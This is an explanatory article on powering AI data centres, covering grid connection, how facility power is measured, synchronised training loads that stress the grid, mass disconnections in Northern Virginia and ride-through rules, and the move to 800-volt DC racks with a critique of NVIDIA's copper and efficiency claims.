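# Power for AI data centres: grid connection, 800-volt DC distribution and whether electricity limits AI compute

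## How does electricity reach an AI chip, and how is it measured?

An AI data centre is one or more neighbouring buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the computing happens on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), whose best-known maker is Nvidia. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks, cabinets about the size of a fridge. An ordinary corporate data centre uses between 1 and 20 megawatts of electricity, according to *Data Center Power*, a guide from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body. The largest AI site now operating is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its computing equipment could draw 1,246 megawatts at the end of November 2026, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres through satellite images and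 permits. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Sites of this size have raised the question of whether AI developers will run short of electricity before they run short of chips, memory or money.

### Power, energy and voltage

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which equipment uses energy. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. Energy is power added up over time, so a machine that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts the average American household's use at around 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady 1.2 kW. At that rate, one gigawatt would supply about 830,000 homes. A campus drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours each). Grid planners have to build for the most power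 a customer will draw at once, while national statistics mostly count energy.

Voltage, in volts, is the electrical pressure that drives charge along a wire. Current, in amperes or amps, is the rate at which the charge flows. Power is the product of the two:

P = V × I

The same power can therefore travel as a small current at high voltage or a large current at low voltage. A wire's resistance turns some of the energy into heat at a rate of I² × R, where I is the current and R is the resistance. Doubling the voltage halves the current, which cuts the loss in the same wire to a quarter. Sending one gigawatt down a single circuit takes 2,000 amps at 500,000 volts, but about 2.1 million amps at 480 volts. At the lower voltage, the same wire would lose more than a million times as much power if it did not melt first.

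Direct current (DC) flows one way, as from a battery. Alternating current (AC) reverses repeatedly, completing 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in most other places. Grids came to use AC largely because transformers can change its voltage. A transformer is a pair of wire coils around an iron core. An alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in the other, and the ratio of turns in the coils sets the ratio of the voltages. Steady direct current doesn't create a changing field, so a transformer can't change its voltage. Large customers take three-phase AC, in which three conductors carry alternating currents staggered in time. A three-phase line at 500,000 volts needs about 1,150 amps in each conductor to deliver a gigawatt. Chips run only on DC, so a rectifier has to convert AC to DC somewhere between the power station and the processor.

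### From the transmission line to the chip

Bulk power travels along transmission lines at hundreds of kilovolts (kV, thousands of volts). Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns Colossus 2, posted on 29 November 2026 that the site was connecting to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional power supplier, at 500 kV. Such a line ends at a substation near the data centre, where transformers lower the supply to medium voltage, commonly between 13 and 35 kV, and circuit breakers cut it when a fault occurs. According to IEEE, sites of 100 MW or more need their own substation. Smaller sites can usually take medium voltage directly from the utility's local network.

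Medium-voltage cables then carry the power around the campus, because transmitting at a higher voltage wastes less energy and needs less copper. At each building, another transformer lowers the voltage to 480 volts AC, a common level in the United States.

If the grid fails, an automatic transfer switch moves the building over to backup generators, usually diesel. The generators need time to start, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), in effect a large battery with converters on either side, supplies power until they are running. In the conventional design, all the power passes through the UPS all the time. The UPS converts AC to DC, which keeps the battery charged, and then converts the DC back to AC for the rest of the building.

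In the oldest layout described by Texas Instruments, a maker of power electronics, a distribution unit splits this output among the racks, and a power supply in each server converts it to 12-volt DC. Regulators beside the processor then lower the voltage to less than one volt. A later layout has no central UPS and feeds 277 volts AC directly to larger power supplies, each shared by a whole rack. NVIDIA and its partners now want to carry 800-volt DC as far as the rack, which would remove further conversions. In every layout, the wiring is under the most strain in the last few centimetres before the processor. An accelerator that uses 1,250 watts at less than one volt draws more than 1,250 amps, about the current in each conductor of a 500 kV line delivering a gigawatt.

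Each conversion turns some of the energy into heat, and the cooling plant uses more energy to remove it. For an older conventional design, *Power to the People*, by jessfraz, put the loss at 2% in the transformer down to 480 volts, 6 to 12% in the UPS and 3% in the distribution unit, where another transformer lowers 480 volts to 208. These losses before the server add up to 11 to 17%. The total was 21 to 27%, so around ten points arise in the server's power supply and beyond. Modern AI buildings must lose less than 17% before the server, because a loss that large would by itself add 20% to the energy that computing equipment uses. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, estimates that cooling and distribution losses together added only 14.5% in American AI facilities in 2024.

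### What a gigawatt counts

Companies use "gigawatts" for several different quantities when they describe data centres. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) describes the term as industry shorthand for how much power a facility can draw. It gives a total of nearly 7 gigawatts for Stargate, the three companies' $500 billion data centre programme, after the announcement of five more sites.

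An AI data centre's power can be measured in four ways. The smallest figure is the rated power of the accelerators alone, called thermal design power. This is the most power a chip can handle at peak use. IT power covers everything that computes, stores or moves data: the accelerators, the rest of the servers, and the network equipment between them. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and conversion losses. Contracted grid power, or interconnection capacity, is the most the site may take from the grid, and it can be larger or much smaller than facility power.

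Epoch AI has estimated how a data centre's total power draw compares with that of its GPUs, for facilities built around Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak operation. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside it. Switches and management machines outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and other overheads multiply it again by 1.4. The whole facility therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, which account for about 40% of the total.

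SpaceX's stock-market filing says the first cluster at the Colossus 2 data centre has roughly 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets as server power. On that reading, the servers use 1.91 kW per processor, and dividing by the ratio of 1.53 gives 1.25 kW for the accelerator alone. The last column applies the same ratios to a campus with one gigawatt of facility power.

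| What the figure counts | One accelerator | 110,000 accelerators | One-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone | 1.25 kW | 137 MW | 410 MW |
| Servers | 1.91 kW | 210 MW | 627 MW |
| IT power | 2.18 kW | 239 MW | 714 MW |
| Facility power | 3.05 kW | 335 MW | 1,000 MW |

A campus that draws one gigawatt in total would hold about 328,000 accelerators. If the developer meant one gigawatt of IT power, the campus would hold about 460,000 and draw 1.4 GW.

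The factor of 1.4 is the least certain of the three. It is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power, which varies with climate, cooling method and owner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the peak PUE at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. Annual averages are lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025. A PUE of 1.2 raises the GPUs' share from about 40% to 48%, and the Berkeley estimate of 1.145 raises it to 50%. The lower PUE probably explains most of the gap between Epoch AI's figure and the 50 to 60% of energy that Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume*, gives for the largest cloud operators' facilities.

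Public announcements seldom make clear whether a capacity refers to IT power or facility power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that the programme's headline capacities mixed the two. The developer of the Shackelford County campus in Texas reports 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power, given hot summers and a cooling system that uses more electricity to save water. The 1.2 GW figure for nearby Abilene already includes cooling, and the campus's IT power is 824 MW. Shackelford is therefore about two thirds larger than Abilene on either measure, although its headline figure is only slightly higher.

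Grid supply can differ from both. Voltgrid News reported that in August 2026 the Memphis city utility was supplying less than 160 MW to SpaceX's two campuses there, while Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2 alone at 946 MW. Gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi made this gap possible. Musk said the new TVA link would bring "almost a gigawatt" more, but the only approval on record, from August, was for a load of more than 100 MW.

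More often, a site contracts for more power than it uses. Smith and colleagues put average use of interconnection capacity at around 50%, because operators want spare capacity for failures and maintenance, though they warn that the evidence is thin. This ratio makes a large difference to forecasts. Their central estimate is that all American data centres, AI and otherwise, will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, up from 192 TWh and 4.7% in 2024. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW, which would require 148 GW of grid connections at 50% use.

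How heavily AI servers are used is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it tracks draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. The Berkeley team expects a much lower average across the national fleet. It assumes that by 2030 servers answering users' requests will average 20% of their computing capability, because companies must own enough for the busiest hour, while servers training new models will average 80%. With training taking a fifth of AI server power and idle machines drawing 20% of their rated power, the overall average cannot exceed about 46% of rated power. The Epoch AI and Berkeley figures are percentages of different quantities, so they do not necessarily conflict, but nobody outside the companies has good measurements. If idle power and the average use of servers answering requests were each 30% instead of 20%, the 2030 forecast would rise by 133 TWh with no additional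 servers or grid connections.

### All the world's AI chips

Epoch AI uses chip sales to estimate AI's total power demand worldwide. It multiplies the number of AI chips of each type that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold since the start of 2022 by that type's rated power, then multiplies the sum by 2.5 to cover the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and losses. The estimate for the end of 2025 is about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW and well above the Netherlands' peak of 19 GW.

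The chips themselves draw only about 12 GW of this total. The rest depends on the multiplier, which comes from a single Nvidia rack design but is applied to a very mixed fleet. If every site had the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI uses for Google and Amazon, the total would be closer to 25 GW. The method also assumes that every chip sold is installed and running at full power at the same time, and the last quarter's sales are partly extrapolated. The total is best read as the capacity needed to run all the chips at once. Actual average consumption would be lower, perhaps 18 to 24 GW if the 60 to 80% range applies at every site.

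The total has grown since. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database now have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power together. Epoch estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If the untracked sites use as much power per unit of computing, the world total for facility power is around 44 GW, with a range of 26 to 68 GW based on that interval.

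### The largest sites

Companies rarely publish how many chips a building holds, so Epoch AI often estimates the building's IT power from its cooling units. These stand around the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph them, and their type, number and size indicate how much heat they can remove and hence how much IT power they serve. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity from seven cooling towers, almost exactly what a permit stated. Other estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI reckons that about 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

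Colossus 2 now leads the ranking at 1,246 MW, followed by New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Abilene is third, ahead of Meta's Prometheus at 676 MW and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta at 636 MW. Colossus 2 also led in September 2026, with 946 MW. On 19 October Epoch AI raised its estimate for New Carlisle from 910 to 1,037 MW, and the site ranked first when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* appeared in early November. The errors Epoch AI reports are large enough that the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

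The trend is better established than the ranking. In September Epoch AI calculated that the record power capacity for a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record was 237 MW in August 2024, at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska. It has grown a little more than fivefold in the 28 months since, an average doubling time of just under twelve months.

Announced projects are a poor guide to future data centre capacity. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counted more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW that developers had announced since early 2021. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started and completion looks likely. The largest site on its list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, which means between 2.7 and 3.2 GW for the whole facility.

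## Why does an AI cluster's demand swing, and why does that trouble the grid?

A data centre that runs thousands of unrelated jobs draws fairly steady power, because some servers get busier while others go quiet. If the power draw of each of N servers varies independently by a typical amount σ, the total varies by only σ√N. Training a large AI model makes the servers' power draw rise and fall together, so the total varies by σN. For 10,000 servers that each vary by one kilowatt, the total then varies by 10 MW rather than 100 kW.

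### Training in lockstep

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes how training makes a cluster's demand swing. Training proceeds in short iterations. Each GPU runs its share of a batch of data through the model, then works backwards to calculate how the model's parameters should change. These calculations keep the chip close to its rated power. The GPUs then combine their results so that every copy of the model receives the same update. The processors mostly wait during this exchange, and their power can fall almost to idle. No GPU can start the next iteration until all have finished, so the whole cluster returns to full power at once. Depending on the size of the job, the dips can come about every second or every few tens of seconds.

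The cluster pauses for longer at checkpoints, when it saves the state of the model to storage. It also pauses when a machine fails, because the other GPUs can't continue without it. One fault can leave thousands of chips idle until the job restarts from its last checkpoint. Engineers can overlap some of the communication with computation, but most training methods still synchronise the GPUs at the end of each iteration. Letting GPUs update the model at different times would remove that step, but such methods have tended to make training less accurate or slower to converge.

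According to NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*, a rack can go from about 30% of full power to 100% and back within milliseconds. If one job ran on all 210 MW of servers in the first cluster at Colossus 2 and nothing smoothed the load, the same percentage swing would change demand by 147 MW.

Power demand from inference, the work of answering users' requests, fluctuates for different reasons. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering literature, attributes the variation to when requests arrive and how much computing each one needs, which is unknown until the answer is complete. Across many independent requests, these fluctuations partly cancel out. Training demand looks steadier from hour to hour, much like that of a large factory, and most of its variation occurs within seconds.

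### Why the frequency matters

Choukse and colleagues recorded the power drawn by racks of NVIDIA H100 GPUs during a large training job and separated the waveform into its component frequencies. Most of the energy in the fluctuations lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), or cycles lasting from a third of a second to five seconds.

Parts of the power system have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can build up a large oscillation even if each pulse is small. Below 1 Hz, generators in one region can oscillate against those in another through the long lines that connect them. Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants can oscillate against each other. From about 7 Hz to more than 100 Hz, the heavy sections of a steam turbine and its generator can twist against each other along their shared shaft, and the shaft may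 eventually crack from fatigue.

The measured waveform overlaps the two lower frequency ranges. The shaft frequencies are higher, but an abrupt swing also contains higher-frequency components. A perfect square wave that moves up and down by 100 MW once a second has a component with an amplitude of 64 MW at 1 Hz and another of 9 MW at 7 Hz. Real waveforms have softer edges, so their 7 Hz component should be smaller, although even a small one may be enough to excite a resonant shaft.

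The joint study's example of a damaging pattern is an oscillation that an unstable gas-fired unit in Florida set off in January 2019. The source driving it was about 200 MW, and it stopped only when operators took the unit out of service, though it caused no serious disruption. Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronised part of a training load could be much larger, but they report no case of a training run damaging a generator. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) also warns of premature damage to turbines, in slides that promote the company's own grid stabiliser. The oscillations are better documented than the damage. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, reports in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that it has observed large loads producing "significant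 oscillations" within seconds, too fast for operators to respond.

Utilities can limit how fast a customer's demand rises or falls, in megawatts per second, and how much it fluctuates in the short term. They can also limit fluctuations by frequency. In one typical specification, no more than 20% of the energy in the fluctuations may fall between 0.1 and 20 Hz. Limits differ between utilities, so a cluster that is acceptable in one place may need extra equipment in another.

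### Smoothing the load

The quickest remedy to install is software that keeps the GPUs busy during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that monitors each GPU and runs matrix multiplications when its activity drops. Firefly could hold a GPU at its full rated power, and it slowed the training job by less than 5%. However, it used many of the servers' CPU cores to check the GPUs every millisecond, and a crash in the filler program could bring down the training job. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar method that relies on a new millisecond-scale signal of GPU activity.

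NVIDIA's GB200 chips can do much the same in hardware. An operator sets a minimum power level, the fastest permitted rise and fall, and how long the chip should stay at the minimum after work stops. When the joint study simulated a floor of 90% of rated power on the recorded training job, energy use rose by 10.5%. That is a substantial increase compared with the Berkeley estimate of 14.5% for cooling and distribution losses together. Even then, the chip's power could vary by 20% of its rating, because the floor can't go above 90% and brief peaks reach 110%. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the operator would therefore need other measures as well.

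Storage avoids most of the waste, because it charges during the pauses and discharges when the chips are busy. Capacitors are the fastest kind. They hold little energy but can release it almost instantly. In the GB300 system, they take up about half the volume of the power supply and store 65 joules for each GPU. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports that the capacitors cut peak demand on the grid by 30% while a test rack trained a language model. A lower peak also lets an operator install more racks on the same supply.

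*800 VDC Architecture*, by Huntington and Tu, describes the newer power supplies for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks. Each is rated at 18.3 kW and stores 1,200 joules in capacitors. A watt is a joule per second, so the stored energy could run the supply at full output for 1,200 ÷ 18,300 seconds, or about 66 milliseconds. To smooth the load, though, the capacitors only need to cover the difference between the momentary load and its average. If the load spends equal time at 30% and 100% of the rating, the average is 65%, and the load is always 6.4 kW above or below it. The capacitors absorb 6.4 kW during the low half of each cycle and return it during the high half.

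| Frequency of the swing | Energy to store per supply | Share of 1,200 joules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 320 J | 27% |
| 3 Hz | 1,070 J | 89% |
| 1 Hz | 3,200 J | 267% |
| 0.2 Hz | 16,000 J | 1,330% |

On these assumptions, the capacitors can flatten swings faster than about 2.7 Hz, which leaves most of the 0.2 to 3 Hz range uncovered. Shorter or shallower dips need less energy, which is probably why NVIDIA's test went so well. If the chips used a power floor to keep the load above 90%, the same capacitors could handle swings as slow as 0.4 Hz, but this would waste energy. Choukse and colleagues recommend a similar combination, with rack storage for regular fluctuations and chip-level smoothing for the start and end of a job or for when the storage runs out.

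Rack batteries store far more energy than the capacitors in power supplies. Those in Huntington and Tu's design supply 80 kW for 60 seconds, which is 4.8 million joules, or as much as the capacitors in 4,000 power supplies hold. A swing at 0.2 Hz would use less than 2% of that. In this design, though, the batteries are for backup and the capacitors smooth the swings. Smoothing a load that swings once a second would put a battery through 86,400 cycles a day, which would wear it. A Vera Rubin rack draws 190 to 230 kW, so backing up a whole one would take three sets of these batteries.

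Slower changes call for large batteries where the site meets the grid. Power stations can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand, according to NVIDIA, whereas a training job can start or stop almost at once. If a utility required a 100 MW job to ramp down by no more than 10 MW a minute, the ramp would take ten minutes and use 8.3 megawatt-hours, which a battery could store for later use. GB300 chips can instead burn the energy in a special mode that does no useful work, and can cap their own power at the start of a job. Burning 8.3 megawatt-hours is tolerable if a job seldom stops. Choukse and colleagues rejected putting large capacitors in every rack to handle such rare events because of the cost and space required.

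The same study favours putting the storage for fast swings in the racks, because otherwise the building's cables, transformers and UPS would still carry every swing. Sharing one battery among many racks usually reduces the total battery capacity needed, because the racks peak at different times, but racks training the same model peak together.

### When data centres leave the grid

A cluster can also disconnect from the grid entirely. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia that were using about 1,500 MW switched to backup power in just over a minute. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traced the event to a failed lightning arrester on a 230 kV line. The utility's equipment automatically cut power to the line and reconnected it several times, which is standard practice because many faults clear by themselves. This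 fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Each time, voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds.

The utility did not disconnect any of the customers. A UPS normally switches to its battery during such a dip and returns to the grid soon afterwards. Many of the data centres also had a control that counted dips. It typically moved the site to backup power after three dips in one minute and kept it there until staff reconnected it by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid on the third dip and did not return for hours. Some sites used UPS systems with a flywheel and a diesel engine, which also usually have to be reconnected by hand.

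Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station. When many customers disconnect at once, generators are instead producing too much power, so frequency rises. Voltage also rises because the lines carry less power. In the 2024 incident, frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and voltage at 7% above normal, neither of which was dangerous. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks that had been raising it.

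A larger event followed two years later. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, said that a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. Data centres using 2,970 MW transferred to backup power. Their departure raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to leave the grid. Total demand on PJM's system fell 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, in the largest event of its kind that PJM had seen. Operators restored the balance in nine minutes, well within the 30 that NERC allows. The second wave is more worrying because it shows that one group of data centres can trip another.

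Each transfer keeps a data centre's computers running, but it causes trouble for the grid when so many sites transfer at once. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies copied the same designs from campus to campus and never coordinated their settings with the grid's. Some equipment needs only new settings to stay connected, but Savalia concedes that other changes could take years and that part of the existing fleet can't stay connected at all.

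### Ride-through requirements

A ride-through requirement obliges a customer to stay connected during a disturbance of a given depth and duration. Texas regulators approved one on 9 July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*), and it took effect on 1 August. Where a data centre's settings are in doubt, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, tells planners in its guidance to assume that the data centre will disconnect and not return if voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds. Every dip in the 2024 Virginia event would have been deep and long enough to meet that condition.

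National rules are further behind. NERC's standards don't yet bind data centres, so its first measures went to utilities and grid operators. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (May 2026) set out seven "essential actions", which include collecting data centres' UPS settings, installing fault recorders, and testing new sites at 10% above and below normal voltage with the computers running. Recipients had to report progress by 3 August, but face no penalty for failing to act.

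On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve NERC's standards, ordered NERC to file enforceable ones by the end of the year. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) also requires a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC's draft criteria in May started at 20 MW and 60 kV. The October version covered computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

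NERC's first standards won't set a minimum for ride-through, and PJM's engineers don't expect one until 2027. PJM has been preparing its own. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (September 2026) applies to loads of 50 MW or more. It treats projects that have begun a connection study or signed an agreement by 1 November 2026 as transition cases, and covers existing sites when their owners modify them substantially. Much of the equipment that disconnected in July could therefore keep its present settings for years unless its owners choose to change them.

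## Why are AI racks moving from 54 volts to 800 volts?

The fastest links between AI chips run over copper, which carries signals only a short distance. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, makes the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack work almost as one processor. *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026), cites an estimate that data leaving the rack moves over a network about eight times slower. Many large models run across GPUs that constantly exchange data, so a larger group on fast links makes each answer cheaper. The group can grow only if more GPUs fit within the copper's range.

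NVIDIA calls this a "performance-density trap". Between its Hopper and Blackwell generations, the rated power of a GPU rose by 75%, but the power density of a rack rose 3.4-fold. Packing more GPUs together contributed slightly more to that increase than the higher power of each GPU did.

Power supplies in today's racks convert AC to DC at about 54 volts and feed it to a busbar, a solid copper conductor that runs the height of the rack. Some designs use 48 or 50 volts, which makes little difference. Huntington and Tu describe four generations of NVIDIA's rack power equipment. The first supplies up to 145 kW per rack and the second, for Vera Rubin, up to 330 kW. The third cools all its power supplies with liquid and reaches 570 kW. All three use the 54-volt busbar. The fourth carries 800 VDC through the rack and converts it as close to the chips as possible.

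### Current, copper and space

A one-megawatt rack, NVIDIA's stated goal in 2025, needs about 18,500 amps at 54 volts and 1,250 amps at 800 volts.

| Rack power | Current at 54 V | Current at 800 V |
|---|---|---|
| 145 kW (first generation) | 2,690 A | 181 A |
| 330 kW (second generation) | 6,110 A | 413 A |
| 570 kW (third generation) | 10,560 A | 713 A |
| 1 MW | 18,520 A | 1,250 A |

Raising the voltage from 54 to 800 volts cuts resistive loss in the same conductor by a factor of (800 ÷ 54)², or about 220. Engineers would use most of that gain to shrink the conductor. Cutting its cross-section in proportion to the current would reduce both the copper needed and the loss to about a fifteenth.

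The busbar loses little energy even at 54 volts, though. NVIDIA estimates that a one-megawatt rack at that voltage would need up to 200 kg of copper busbar. If this copper formed two conductors, each two metres tall, they would turn only about 4 kW into heat, or 0.4% of the rack's power, even if the full current ran their whole length. Saving energy in the busbar is therefore a weak reason to change the voltage. The size and weight of the copper and the space that the power supplies occupy are bigger problems.

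A GB200 or GB300 rack holds up to eight shelves of power supplies. NVIDIA calculated that a megawatt-scale rack would need 64 rack units of them. A rack unit is 44 millimetres high, so the shelves would stand 2.8 metres high and leave no room for computers. The power supplies can be moved to a neighbouring cabinet, as in a 50-volt design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. According to Bontigui and colleagues, the busbars connecting the cabinets in that design have to carry 6,000 amps to deliver 300 kW, and they limit how much more power the design can deliver. At 800 volts, delivering 300 kW takes only 375 amps, which ordinary cables can carry.

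Racks will still need some conversion equipment, but much less. According to Bizo (2026), in *Vendors gearing up for 800V DC adoption*, supplies that convert 800 volts to a lower DC voltage need a third or less of the space that AC supplies take up. The first racks to accept 800 VDC will use such supplies to feed the same 54-volt busbar as before. They will have more room for chips, but the amount of copper in the busbar won't fall until the fourth generation.

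Engineers disagree about when 54 volts stops being practical. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of the engineering literature, puts the first difficulties at around 120 kW per rack. NVIDIA put them at 200 kW in 2025, but now plans to extend the 54-volt busbar to 570 kW with better cooling. Bontigui and colleagues point out that three-phase AC can still supply Vera Rubin racks, which draw around 200 kW each, so they regard the first 800-volt installations as voluntary. They expect 800 volts to become necessary with Kyber, NVIDIA's later rack design, at around 600 kW or more.

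### Low voltage, despite the name

NVIDIA originally called its design "800 V HVDC", for high-voltage direct current, but later dropped the "HV". The label was easy to confuse with HVDC transmission, which carries bulk power between regions at hundreds of kilovolts. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) follows an international classification in which anything up to 1,500 volts DC is low voltage. Although 800 volts can still kill, makers can use many existing low-voltage products and rules.

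The two technologies also have different uses. An 800-volt busway carries at most a few megawatts over the length of a room. Higher voltages would reduce the current further, and Lee and colleagues list ±750 volts among the options for distribution inside buildings. But Huntington and Tu consider 800 volts the highest voltage the industry can broadly adopt at the rack, where the converters must fit beside the computers.

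### Claims about copper

The rack busbars of a one-gigawatt data centre could need 200,000 kg of copper, or 200 tonnes, according to NVIDIA's first post on the design. When it was published in 2025, the post gave the figure as "up to half a million tons", which is 2,500 times more. A reader on NVIDIA's forum objected that 1,000 racks at 200 kg each make only 200 tonnes. A reply suggested that the figure should have been half a million pounds, which is roughly right, since 200 tonnes is about 441,000 pounds. Even at $15,000 a tonne, 200 tonnes of copper would cost $3 million. By comparison, Bontigui and colleagues estimate that electrical equipment typically costs $3.6 to $4.8 million per megawatt, or at least $3.6 billion for the whole site.

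Outside the rack, 800 VDC would replace AC at 415 or 480 volts, so the gain is much smaller than from replacing 54 volts. NVIDIA claims in its post that a conductor of the same size can carry 85% more power than at 415 volts AC, and that copper needs fall by 45%. Both figures describe the same gain, because carrying 1.85 times as much power per kilogram of copper means using 46% less copper for the same power.

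NVIDIA's post does not show the calculation, but one way to reconstruct it is to count wires. A DC circuit has three (positive, return and earth), while a three-phase AC circuit can have five (three live wires, a neutral and an earth). The AC circuit's power is √3 times the product of voltage and current. The comparison below assumes that all the wires are the same thickness and that each live wire carries the same current.

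| Circuit | Watts per amp | Wires | Watts per amp per wire | Gain from 800 VDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 VDC | 800 | 3 | 267 | – |
| 415 VAC with neutral | 719 | 5 | 144 | 85% |
| 415 VAC without neutral | 719 | 4 | 180 | 48% |
| 480 VAC without neutral | 831 | 4 | 208 | 28% |

The calculation gives exactly 85% only if the AC circuit includes a neutral wire, which the newest equipment doesn't need. Huntington and Tu describe power supplies for Vera Rubin's power racks that take all three phases directly, at 415 to 480 volts, with no neutral connection. So 28% is the fairer figure for an American building at 480 volts. At the same current, the DC circuit carries slightly less power than the 480-volt AC circuit, so the whole saving comes from having fewer wires. Earth wires are often thinner than live ones, which would change all these percentages.

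In October 2025, NVIDIA said that the same wire gauge can carry 157% more power at 800 volts DC than at 415 volts AC. Comparing 800 volts divided by three wires with 415 volts divided by four gives the same percentage. If NVIDIA calculated it this way, it left out the factor of √3 for three-phase AC power, and the correct gain is 48%. ABB, an electrical equipment maker and NVIDIA partner, reports that low-voltage DC has improved the use of conductors by up to 20% in other industries. On its current product page, NVIDIA gives no percentages and says the savings depend on the building's design.

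### How much energy does it save?

NVIDIA also claims that 800 VDC improves end-to-end efficiency by up to 5%. Bontigui and colleagues reach a similar result with a model that multiplies the efficiencies of every stage between the grid and the chip. In their model, an AC building with a central UPS delivers 82.0% of its power to the chips. Adding 800-volt power racks raises this only to 83.7%, because the two conversions they introduce, which are 97.5% and 97.0% efficient, together lose almost as much power as the single 94%-efficient power supply they replace. Removing the central UPS raises the total to 86.5%. Using one large rectifier for the whole hall raises it to 86.9%, and using a solid-state transformer, which converts medium-voltage AC to 800 VDC in a single device, raises it to 87.4%.

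Much of the gain comes from removing the UPS, which can be done without moving to 800 volts. Google and Meta stopped using a UPS years ago in buildings that distribute AC, and put batteries in the racks instead. Without the UPS's 3% loss, the AC chain's efficiency would rise from 82.0% to about 84.5%, and the best 800-volt design's lead would shrink from 5.4 percentage points to 2.9. All these figures come from a model, and Bontigui and colleagues thank two makers of solid-state transformers for contributing to the article.

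Some other claims are much higher. Enverus, an energy analysis firm, models a rise in efficiency from 79.8% to 93.8%, and makers of solid-state transformers promise more than 97%. These figures probably leave out the last conversion, in the regulators beside the processor. Bontigui and colleagues put the efficiency of that stage at 92% in every design, which would limit the whole chain to at most 92%.

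The same efficiency gain can also be reported as different percentages. An increase in efficiency from 82.0% to 87.4% is a gain of 5.4 percentage points, a 6% cut in the energy drawn from the grid, or a 30% cut in losses. DatacenterDynamics' *Open Compute power distribution doesn't travel well* made this point about an earlier Google design, whose "30 percent improvement" meant something like a fall in distribution losses from 9% to 6%.

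For a site with a fixed grid connection, the full gain would allow about 6.6% more computing. That is worth having, but the capacity of the largest AI site has been doubling roughly every year, so a 6.6% increase equals about one month of growth.

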